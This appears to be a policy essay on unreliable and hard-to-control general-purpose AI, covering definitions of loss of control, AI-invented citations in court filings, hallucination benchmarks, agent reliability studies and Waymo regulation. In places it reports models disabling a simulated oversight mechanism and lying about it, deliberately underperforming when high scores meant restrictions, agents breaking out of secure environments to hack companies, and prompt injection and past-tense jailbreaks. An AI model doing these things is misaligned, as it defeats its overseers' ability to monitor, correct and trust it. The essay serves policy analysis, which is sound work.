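# Policy challenges of unreliable and hard-to-control general-purpose AI

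## General-purpose AI, two ways it fails, and the tasks of government

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many different tasks. A single program can draft a contract, write software, answer a medical question and describe a photograph. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop it, and people use it in offices, schools, hospitals and laboratories. It raises many policy issues, including copyright and jobs. Two of these issues arise even when nobody intends harm: the technology makes mistakes that are hard to foresee, and versions that act on their own sometimes exceed the limits people have set for them. Governments have to decide what evidence to require before a system is released, how to monitor it afterwards and what to do when it fails.

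The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the broadest international survey of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It contains no policy recommendations.

### Models, systems and agents

The core of general-purpose AI is a model, a large network of simple computing units whose connections carry numerical weights. The developer (the company that trains the model) runs enormous amounts of text, images or sound through the network, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Further rounds of training reward the kinds of output the developer wants. Nobody programs the resulting behaviour by hand. Bengio and colleagues point out that even developers often cannot explain what a model does or show that a particular failure will not occur.

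An AI system is a model combined with other components. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the model GPT-5 with a chat window, content filters and access to the web. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions such as running code, browsing or sending messages. An agent repairing a faulty program reads the files, changes some lines, runs the program, checks the result and tries again. It may take many such steps before a person looks at any of them.

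A system's operator is whoever runs it at a given moment. A hospital that builds an appointment assistant on another company's model is an operator but not a developer, while a company testing its own unreleased model is both. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer may not know who the operators are and cannot recall the copies.

### Unreliability, loss of control and misuse

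An AI system is unreliable if it fails to do an assigned task correctly or consistently while staying within the limits set for it. Examples from Bengio and colleagues include chatbots that cited nonexistent court precedents or bereavement fares, and image classifiers that failed when the background lighting changed. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Such failures have generally become rarer. Developers can train a model on inputs designed to cause errors, or connect it to a database so that it can look up facts, but no combination of methods yet makes models reliable enough for critical uses. Unreliability is more serious in agents, because an error can take effect before anyone has read it.

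Loss of control occurs when AI acts outside its operator's limits and the operator cannot promptly correct or stop it. A control incident occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, even if it harms no outsiders and the operator steps in quickly. The US government has its own definition of "control incident".

Misuse differs from both. A person wants the harmful result, and the AI does what that person asks.

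These definitions are harder to apply when the same mistake could fall under either one. Suppose a company tells an agent to delete out-of-date customer records, and the agent deletes the wrong database table. If it had permission to change that table, this is unreliability, however large the loss, because the agent stayed within its limits and did the job badly. If there is no backup, the damage is permanent, but it is still not a loss of control, since the operator can switch the agent off. If the company had put the table off limits, the same mistake would be a control incident, even though error was the only cause. Classifying incidents by whether the agent exceeded its limits, rather than by its motive, is practical because an investigator can read permissions and logs. It is also consistent with *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which holds that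 "pure malfunctions" could set off a loss of control even if developers had solved the problem of giving AI the right goals.

An agent may also knowingly cross a boundary to finish its task. "Knowingly" can mean that the agent acts against a prohibition that appears in its instructions or written reasoning, and need not imply consciousness. Such an agent may be entirely reliable in the narrow sense, and it would pass a test that scores only the finished task. In laboratory trials that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

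The usual explanation is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers or users intend. It can arise because the reward used in training only approximates the real aim. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering. A model may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The best-known boundary crossing outside the laboratory is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that no human directed the individual steps.

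An agent that an attacker has tricked is harder to classify. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a database, and the agent reads them and carries them out against its user's wishes. This is misuse by an outsider rather than the operator, because the attacker intends the harm. The attack succeeds because of a weakness in reliability, and Bengio and colleagues discuss it in their chapter on that subject. It is not a control incident in the sense above, because the agent was following instructions, though they came from the attacker. An operator watching it happen may be unable to tell the difference, and would start by cutting off the agent's access in either case.

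A failure can often be explained in more than one way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a spacecraft launched on a cold morning with an O-ring, a rubber seal, that could not cope with the temperature. The fault lies with the seal if we assume the decision to launch was sound, or with the decision if we take the seal's limits as given. Which explanation we choose affects policy. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the UN panel treated the Hugging Face break-in primarily as a failure of the model when it was a failure of corporate oversight, and so pushed aside the ordinary tools of corporate liability. They have a point about emphasis, but the panel's own press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives neglected cybersecurity as the immediate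 lesson before it turns to how developers train agents. The two diagnoses are compatible, and a government that accepts both has more to regulate.

### Degrees of loss of control

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether it must be hard to reverse. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader definition, in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is broader still, listing AI that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would seem to include the wrongly deleted table.

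Stix and colleagues, of the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed these and other definitions and found no consensus. Definitions from older industries did little to settle the question. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flightpath, which it may still recover from. In cybersecurity, it can mean that someone has gained access to personal data. Part of the worry is that officials who call every malfunction a loss of control will be less credible when a serious one occurs.

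Their answer is a scale with two axes. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm. After plotting 12 scenarios from the literature, they distinguish three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain, and its economic damage stays below the threshold at which US agencies treat an event as national.
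- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The boundaries are rough, as the paper notes, and it uses economic impact as a proxy for both persistence and severity. A program that copied itself from server to server and that nobody could remove, but that did little damage, would rank high on persistence and low on severity, so it fits none of the three degrees well. For an operator in the middle of an incident, the useful question is whether it can stop the activity alone and at once, only with outside help, only by shutting down services that people depend on, or not at all. The events at Hugging Face would probably count as deviation on the Apollo scale, since people did stop them.

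### Setting standards, monitoring use and responding to incidents

Governments face the same three tasks with general-purpose AI as with medicines and aircraft. A drug regulator sets the standard that a drug must meet before sale, collects reports of side effects once patients take it, and can order it off the market. An aviation regulator certifies aircraft, collects reports of defects and near misses (events that stop short of an incident but create a foreseeable risk of one), and can ground aircraft. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, names aviation and medicine as fields to learn from, but warns that their practices may not be enough for agents that grow more capable and harder to monitor.

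Setting a standard is harder because the product has no fixed purpose. A drug trial tests whether a compound treats a named disease at a named dose, but no finite set of trials covers everything people will ask of a general-purpose model. Evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) have also proved a poor guide to how models behave in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests barely changed. Other researchers got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Models also increasingly identify test prompts as tests, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Computer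 scientists cannot yet offer an assurance comparable to the numerical reliability thresholds that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet. How to assess the risk of losing control is still a research question, and it has its own heading in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

A regulator can avoid part of this difficulty by setting rules for the model's surroundings instead of the model itself. Stix and colleagues recommend examining where an agent works, what it can reach and what it has authority to do, then granting only what the task requires. An agent that sorts a company's mail, for example, does not need permission to delete it. Such a rule applies whatever the model's hidden tendencies are, but it also makes the agent less useful, and commercial pressure favours wider permissions.

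Monitoring general-purpose AI is harder than monitoring drugs because the developer holds the evidence. Doctors with no tie to a drug's manufacturer can see its side effects. The developer of a general-purpose model knows what data went into training, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but much of this never leaves the company, partly for legitimate reasons such as trade secrets and security. Outsiders can hardly repeat the work, since building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the most capable models may be running inside the company before the public knows of them. Cooperation from one company would not be enough either, because no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes.

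The pace of change makes both tasks harder. Leading models improve from month to month, while a major law takes years to pass. An aircraft type, by contrast, can stay in service for decades. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that models perform much better when they compute for longer while answering, and a training threshold does not count this extra computing power.

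Governments have difficulty responding when a general-purpose AI model fails because copies of it cross borders. An aviation authority can ground a fleet because it knows where the aircraft are, but a model that a company trained in one country may run in data centres in several others. Applications in health care, finance and education may all depend on it, so a single fault affects all of them, as does a shutdown. If the weights are open, a government cannot reach every copy with an order to any one party. Victims also have trouble holding anyone accountable, because responsibility is spread over the developer, the builder of the application, the operator and the user.

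### Acting on incomplete evidence

The reliability challenges that Bengio and colleagues describe for policymakers are fairly ordinary. Governments have to weigh the benefits of agents against their failures, ensure that operators and users get accurate information about performance, and decide who is liable for harm, which is especially difficult when several agents interact and nobody can tell where the error began. Loss of control is a more unusual challenge because governments must prepare for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are all uncertain. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Policymakers must still decide how to support better tests and whether to restrict what agents may do in settings such as power grids and finance, where restrictions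 would sacrifice some benefits but allowing agents to act may be unsafe.

Behind these choices lies what the same work calls the "evidence dilemma". Its premises are these:

1. The abilities of general-purpose AI change quickly.
2. Evidence about its risks, and about which safeguards work, arrives slowly.
3. Rules that governments make on thin evidence may be ineffective or harmful, and may become entrenched.
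4. Waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm in the meantime.

Acting at any time therefore carries some risk, but the risk varies by measure. Entrenchment is a real danger for a rule that fixes a technical detail, such as a computing threshold. The danger is smaller for a duty to report incidents, because it produces some of the missing evidence and a legislature can narrow it later. The slow arrival of evidence is also partly a matter of choice, since companies already hold some of it. Waiting is more dangerous when the harm cannot be reversed. A government can learn from a run of bad medical answers and tighten its rules, although people will already have been hurt, but it could not learn this way from strict loss of control.

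*The International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which it defined strictly, and that agents still lost track of long tasks. By 1 July, the UN panel's preliminary report, which Global Issues summarised in *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026), predicted that agents would soon complete work that takes human programmers days or weeks. It also found growing evidence of agents that violate instructions. That summer, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #79*.

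Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in September that the conditions for losing control had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": the agents had a goal at odds with what people wanted, they could act on it, and their environment allowed them to. His statement goes well beyond the February assessment, although the activity stopped and so did not meet the February definition. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

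## Invented citations in court filings

Courts have the fullest public record of general-purpose AI failing in professional work. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited decision exists. When it does not, the judge often says so in a written order. Such invented output, usually called "hallucination", is a problem of unreliability, not loss of control.

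The problem became famous with *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two New York lawyers had used ChatGPT to research a brief against an airline, and at least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. When the court asked to see the opinions, the lawyers handed in copies that ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris who keeps the public database *AI Hallucination Cases*, has found slightly earlier rulings from Brazil and Australia, but notes that *Mata* is the landmark that later courts cite.

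### Why false citations look right

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, and American case citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, volume number, law report, page and year. A model trained on huge numbers of them can produce a correctly formatted citation to a decision that does not exist. Training does little to discourage this. Scoring that counts only correct answers favours a model that always guesses over one that admits it is unsure, as Demir explains in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Demir asked six language models multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided, and in some questions replaced the correct answer with "none of these". The models picked a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of those questions. Products that search a legal database before answering do better, but they still make errors on 17% to 33% of queries, according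 to a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

A quick database search can show that a cited decision does not exist. Citing a real decision that does not support the argument is an error much harder to catch, because someone has to read the decision. Demir found 933 matters involving this second kind of error among the 2,203 in Charlotin's database at the time.

Newer models have also made citations more laborious to check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found that these models put more citations in each document and cite more obscure cases, whereas GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases that a lawyer might recognise. Lawyers caught filing invented citations have often said they lacked time. People without lawyers often do not know that AI can invent cases, and few have access to a commercial legal database.

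### How many cases there are

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. With some exceptions, he includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The count therefore omits false citations that nobody noticed, and some entries record only a warning.

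The database held 149 cases in June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, 2025), 712 by that December (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*), and 1,455 by mid-May 2026. Some of the early growth came from adding older decisions, since Charlotin began collecting only in April 2025 and had two years of them to find.

Most of the people caught had no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved self-represented people and 587 involved lawyers. Lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The British barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate collection of confirmed and suspected UK cases. In Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, he provisionally attributes 64 of the 100 entries to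 self-represented people and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Judges have made the same mistake. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives a worldwide figure of 16 as of April 2026.

### How courts responded

Courts have been able to deal with invented citations under existing law. Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil procedure rules, whoever signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, whatever tool produced the draft. In 2024 the American Bar Association confirmed that lawyers' ordinary duties cover generative AI, and that how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Judges have accordingly punished the person who signed the filing.

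Monetary penalties are typically modest. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found that 158 listed a monetary penalty, with a median of $3,000, and 116 listed a professional sanction such as a suspension. The monetary penalties include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. The largest, about $110,000, came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. Someone had deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that relied on them, which the court called a coverup.

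Candour often affects the penalty. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit made a similar remark when it fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

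Some penalties have been much heavier. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs, a national record according to an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). The client may have more at stake than the lawyer. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a client's murder conviction contained police testimony invented by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

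Many courts have added their own rules. US judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to requirements to disclose AI use. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address false output. Its State Bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch that its citations and quotations are not fabricated. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it. Such a certificate largely repeats what a signature already means, although it may remind a hurried lawyer to check the citations.

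### Whether sanctions work

For two years, there was little sign that sanctions deterred lawyers from citing invented cases. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison guessed that the publicity around *Mata* would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. He later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). A federal court in Indiana concluded in February 2025 that lighter sanctions had failed to deter the conduct, but cases involving lawyers still multiplied that year.

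The number of new cases began to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November, a pace that would bring the fourth-quarter total to about 200. Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. His database held 712 matters in December 2025, but by October 2026 it held 939 that dated from before 2026. Even at the five or six new cases a day that Ochsner reported, the rest of that December cannot account for the difference. Decisions also come well after the filings they concern. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware ruling of November 2026 that dealt with a brief from the year before.

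Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall. Evidence up to the end of 2025 only partly supports this. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of false citations dropped from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Models released in 2026 may well be better. Sanctions may also have helped, but the overall count doesn't show how much each cause contributed. A quarterly comparison of lawyers with self-represented people would be more informative. Better models should help both groups, but only lawyers can lose a licence, so a steeper fall among lawyers would point to deterrence.

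A count of cases is also hard to interpret without knowing how many filings involve AI. If AI-assisted filings triple while cases double, the risk in each filing has fallen by a third. AI use has certainly grown. In a study described in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the share of examined complaints in Santa Clara County, California, that showed signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Such estimates depend heavily on the detector's settings, and one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints. Still, cases could have risen through 2025 even if each AI-assisted filing became less likely to contain an invented citation. The fall in 2026 is better evidence of improvement, provided that judges still write up the cases they notice. A judge who has seen a dozen may ignore the invented citation without writing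 about it.

Science has a better measure of invented citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented ones appeared in 2025. A court system could do something similar on a small scale by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each year. That would produce an error rate that includes the errors opponents and judges missed.

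### Who should have to check

There are good reasons to put the duty on the user. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know whether a given paragraph will end up in a novel or a court filing, while the person who signs the filing knows what it is for and can look up the cases. The duty also works when nobody knows which tool caused the error, because there is always a signature on the filing. The database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers.

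One objection is that checking AI's work uses up the time it saves. The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj calls this the "verification-value paradox", and the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) sets out his hypothesis that any gain in efficiency brings a matching need for verification. A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), points out that the argument lacks robust empirical evidence and that lawyers use AI for other parts of a file as well as research. Both can be right, because how convincing the paradox is depends on the task. It is most convincing for legal research, where checking whether a decision supports an argument means reading it, which is much of the work the lawyer hoped to avoid. It is less convincing for a first draft of a letter about facts the lawyer already knows.

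Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and tested whether AI agents could find them. An agent running GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but fewer than half of its warnings were correct. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its warnings were correct. At those rates, a lawyer would still have had to read the cases, though stronger models have come out since.

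The other main objection, that developers have no reason to improve because the fines never reach them, is overstated. Companies that sell research tools to lawyers want to keep their customers, and if Charlotin is right about the recent fall, developers have already made progress without fines. But caution has a commercial cost. The most cautious model in Demir's test declined to answer 26% of the questions that had a correct answer, while the conventional language models declined fewer than 8%. A developer that loses customers over unhelpful answers and pays nothing for false ones will be tempted to let its model guess. Making developers pay for some of the harm would change that incentive, though it raises wider questions of liability.

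The duty to check citations is hardest to justify for people who cannot check them. The US federal courts' records system charges by the page, commercial databases can cost up to $100 a query, and the free alternatives are incomplete and often lack the official page numbers. The Canadian non-profit CanLII publishes judgments from all the country's courts for free, so it was reasonable for a tribunal there to say that checking a citation takes "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues argue for similar access in the United States, along with guidance for self-represented people on the risks of AI. They warn that without these measures, heavier sanctions may drive those people away from a tool that could help them most. Governments can publish the law in full themselves, which would make the existing duty fairer without weakening it.

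### Errors in work that governments buy

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte partially refunded the Australian government for a report containing mistakes that AI had allegedly generated. Yuvaraj sees the episode as a prototype for negligence claims against lawyers whose AI-generated advice is wrong.

A consultant's report gets less hostile scrutiny than a court filing, which the other side has every reason to check for false citations. A department may commission a report because it lacks the time or expertise to do the work itself, which also makes it less likely to notice an invented source. A partial refund does not undo decisions that officials based on the report or set a rule for the next contract. A public buyer can get something closer to the courts' arrangement through a contract that requires the supplier to disclose where it used AI, requires a named person to vouch for the references,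 and lets the department withhold part of the fee until its own staff have checked a sample of them.

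## Reliability tests for AI models, compared with driverless cars

Judges discover AI-invented citations only after someone has filed them. A regulator setting a reliability standard for general-purpose AI would need a requirement it could check before release, such as a maximum error rate on an agreed test. Suitable tests exist, but the regulator would still have to decide which errors to count and how many trials are enough.

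### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, runs a large test of factual reliability. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm gives models no access to the web or other tools and instructs them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

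In autumn 2026 the firm published "hallucination rates" that varied widely between leading models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

It would be easy to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra gets most questions wrong, but the rate leaves out every question that the model answers correctly:

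hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 60% of all questions correctly. If its hallucination rate is 59%, it gives wrong answers to 59% of the remaining 40%, or about 24% of all questions. With a hallucination rate of 4% and the same accuracy, it would give wrong answers to fewer than 2% of all questions.

Someone who relies on the model's answers may care more about the share of them that are wrong. In the example, that is 24 out of 84, or about 28%, if no answer is partially correct. Another benchmark, *KGHaluBench* (2026), excludes abstentions from the denominator in this way for one of its hallucination rates. The same behaviour can therefore produce a figure of 59%, 28% or 24%, so a law that capped "the hallucination rate" would have to specify the formula.

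A cap on this rate alone would also reward a model that never answers anything. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes a net score too, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 67, and answers 79% of all questions correctly. So it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. The model with the best net score therefore has a hallucination rate close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. That may suit a researcher who checks every answer, but a hospital might prefer a model that gives fewer correct answers and abstains more often. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, which is too lenient for questions about drug doses.

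The result also depends on the model's settings and the version of the test. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% was for high effort, which let the model do a lot of computing before it answered, while Artificial Analysis lists it at 4% for medium effort. Version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. A legal threshold would have to specify a version and a setting, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

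A legal limit also needs a fixed test procedure and a tester other than the developer. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that the model's reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% in one afternoon. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of performance, which may be right. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost the same.

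### Long tasks and rare failures

An error rate per question is a poor guide to the reliability of an agent that may take hundreds of steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one error ruins the task, the agent completes about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99^100). To complete 90% of them, it would need to succeed at about 99.9% of steps.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. Errors often cluster, because one misread instruction can make every later step fail. An agent that fails at every step of one task in a hundred and makes no errors in the rest still succeeds at 99% of steps on average, but it completes 99% of its tasks. Repair also raises the success rate. An agent that writes a program, sees it crash and corrects it loses only time, and if it corrects nine errors out of ten, it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks. But some agents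 may become less accurate as a task goes on, and payments and emails are harder to undo than a line of code.

Measuring success on whole tasks is therefore better than extrapolating from single steps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, since the final result may look fine even if the agent did something dangerous along the way. According to the same review, most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic.

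Catastrophic failures are hard to measure because they are rare. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. For small p, the upper limit on p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 474,000.

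Ordinary AI tests are much too small to establish very low error rates. A perfect score on 6,000 questions would only show an error rate below about 1 in 2,000. The trials also have to resemble the work the system will do. Even 300,000 error-free trials on customer complaints would provide almost no evidence of its reliability on medical records.

### Research on the reliability of agents

Researchers at Princeton University have tried to measure reliability separately from average success. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

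- *Consistency*: the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness*: it copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools.
- *Predictability*: its stated confidence matches its results.
- *Safety*: its failures are infrequent and do limited damage.

Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general office and research tasks and on simulated customer service for an airline. Each model did every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made some tools fail.

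They scored consistency of outcome on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. One that always fails scores a perfect 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Over the 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy. The gains in reliability were moderate in customer service and barely noticeable on the more open-ended tasks. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success and broke rules less often. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the study does not cover the much stronger models of autumn 2026.

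Two agents that each succeed on 90% of tasks can be very different to work with. If one always fails on the same tenth of tasks, its operator can give those tasks to a person, but if the other fails at random, its operator has to check everything. One objection is that more capable models will become reliable anyway. This must be true of an agent that always succeeds, since it is also perfectly consistent, but agents well short of that can still differ in how predictably they fail.

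The study also shows how flawed a test can be. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If a regulator had required a score of 95% on the original set, a model would have had to give some wrong answers to pass.

They left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. They recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into real use, with stricter requirements for more autonomous agents. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. This seems a sensible basis for regulation, though it leaves open what the minimum levels should be.

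### How California regulates Waymo

Driverless cars have a single purpose, but regulators have more experience with them than with any other AI that acts on its own in public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. In California it needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and new services may also need approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission, as with Waymo's San Diego expansion (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*).

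California's DMV tightened its rules in April 2026. According to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to open a commercial service. For ordinary cars, each stage of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the company to define the roads and conditions in which its cars will drive themselves, and to certify that they cannot drive themselves anywhere else. Every car must have a recorder that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

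By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate is below 60 per million miles. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in the areas where it operates at 3.77. Serious injuries are rarer, at 0.21 per million miles for human drivers, so a company would need about 14 million miles without one to show that it did better. All the companies with testing permits together drove just over 9 million test miles in a year, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Testing before release could not have shown whether a company's cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers, which is why the safety case and the reports after release are important.

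By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company's analysis found 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo chose the method, but peer-reviewed journals have published it. The crash data come from reports that federal regulators require, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. The analysis raises the human injury rate because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment is debatable but reasonable, and the reduction in crashes is too large to depend on it.

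The comparison is narrower than one might assume from the headline figure. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo had problems.

Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had driven into closed construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because of 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). The remedy was a software update. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reported that this was the sixth recall for Waymo's fleet. Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

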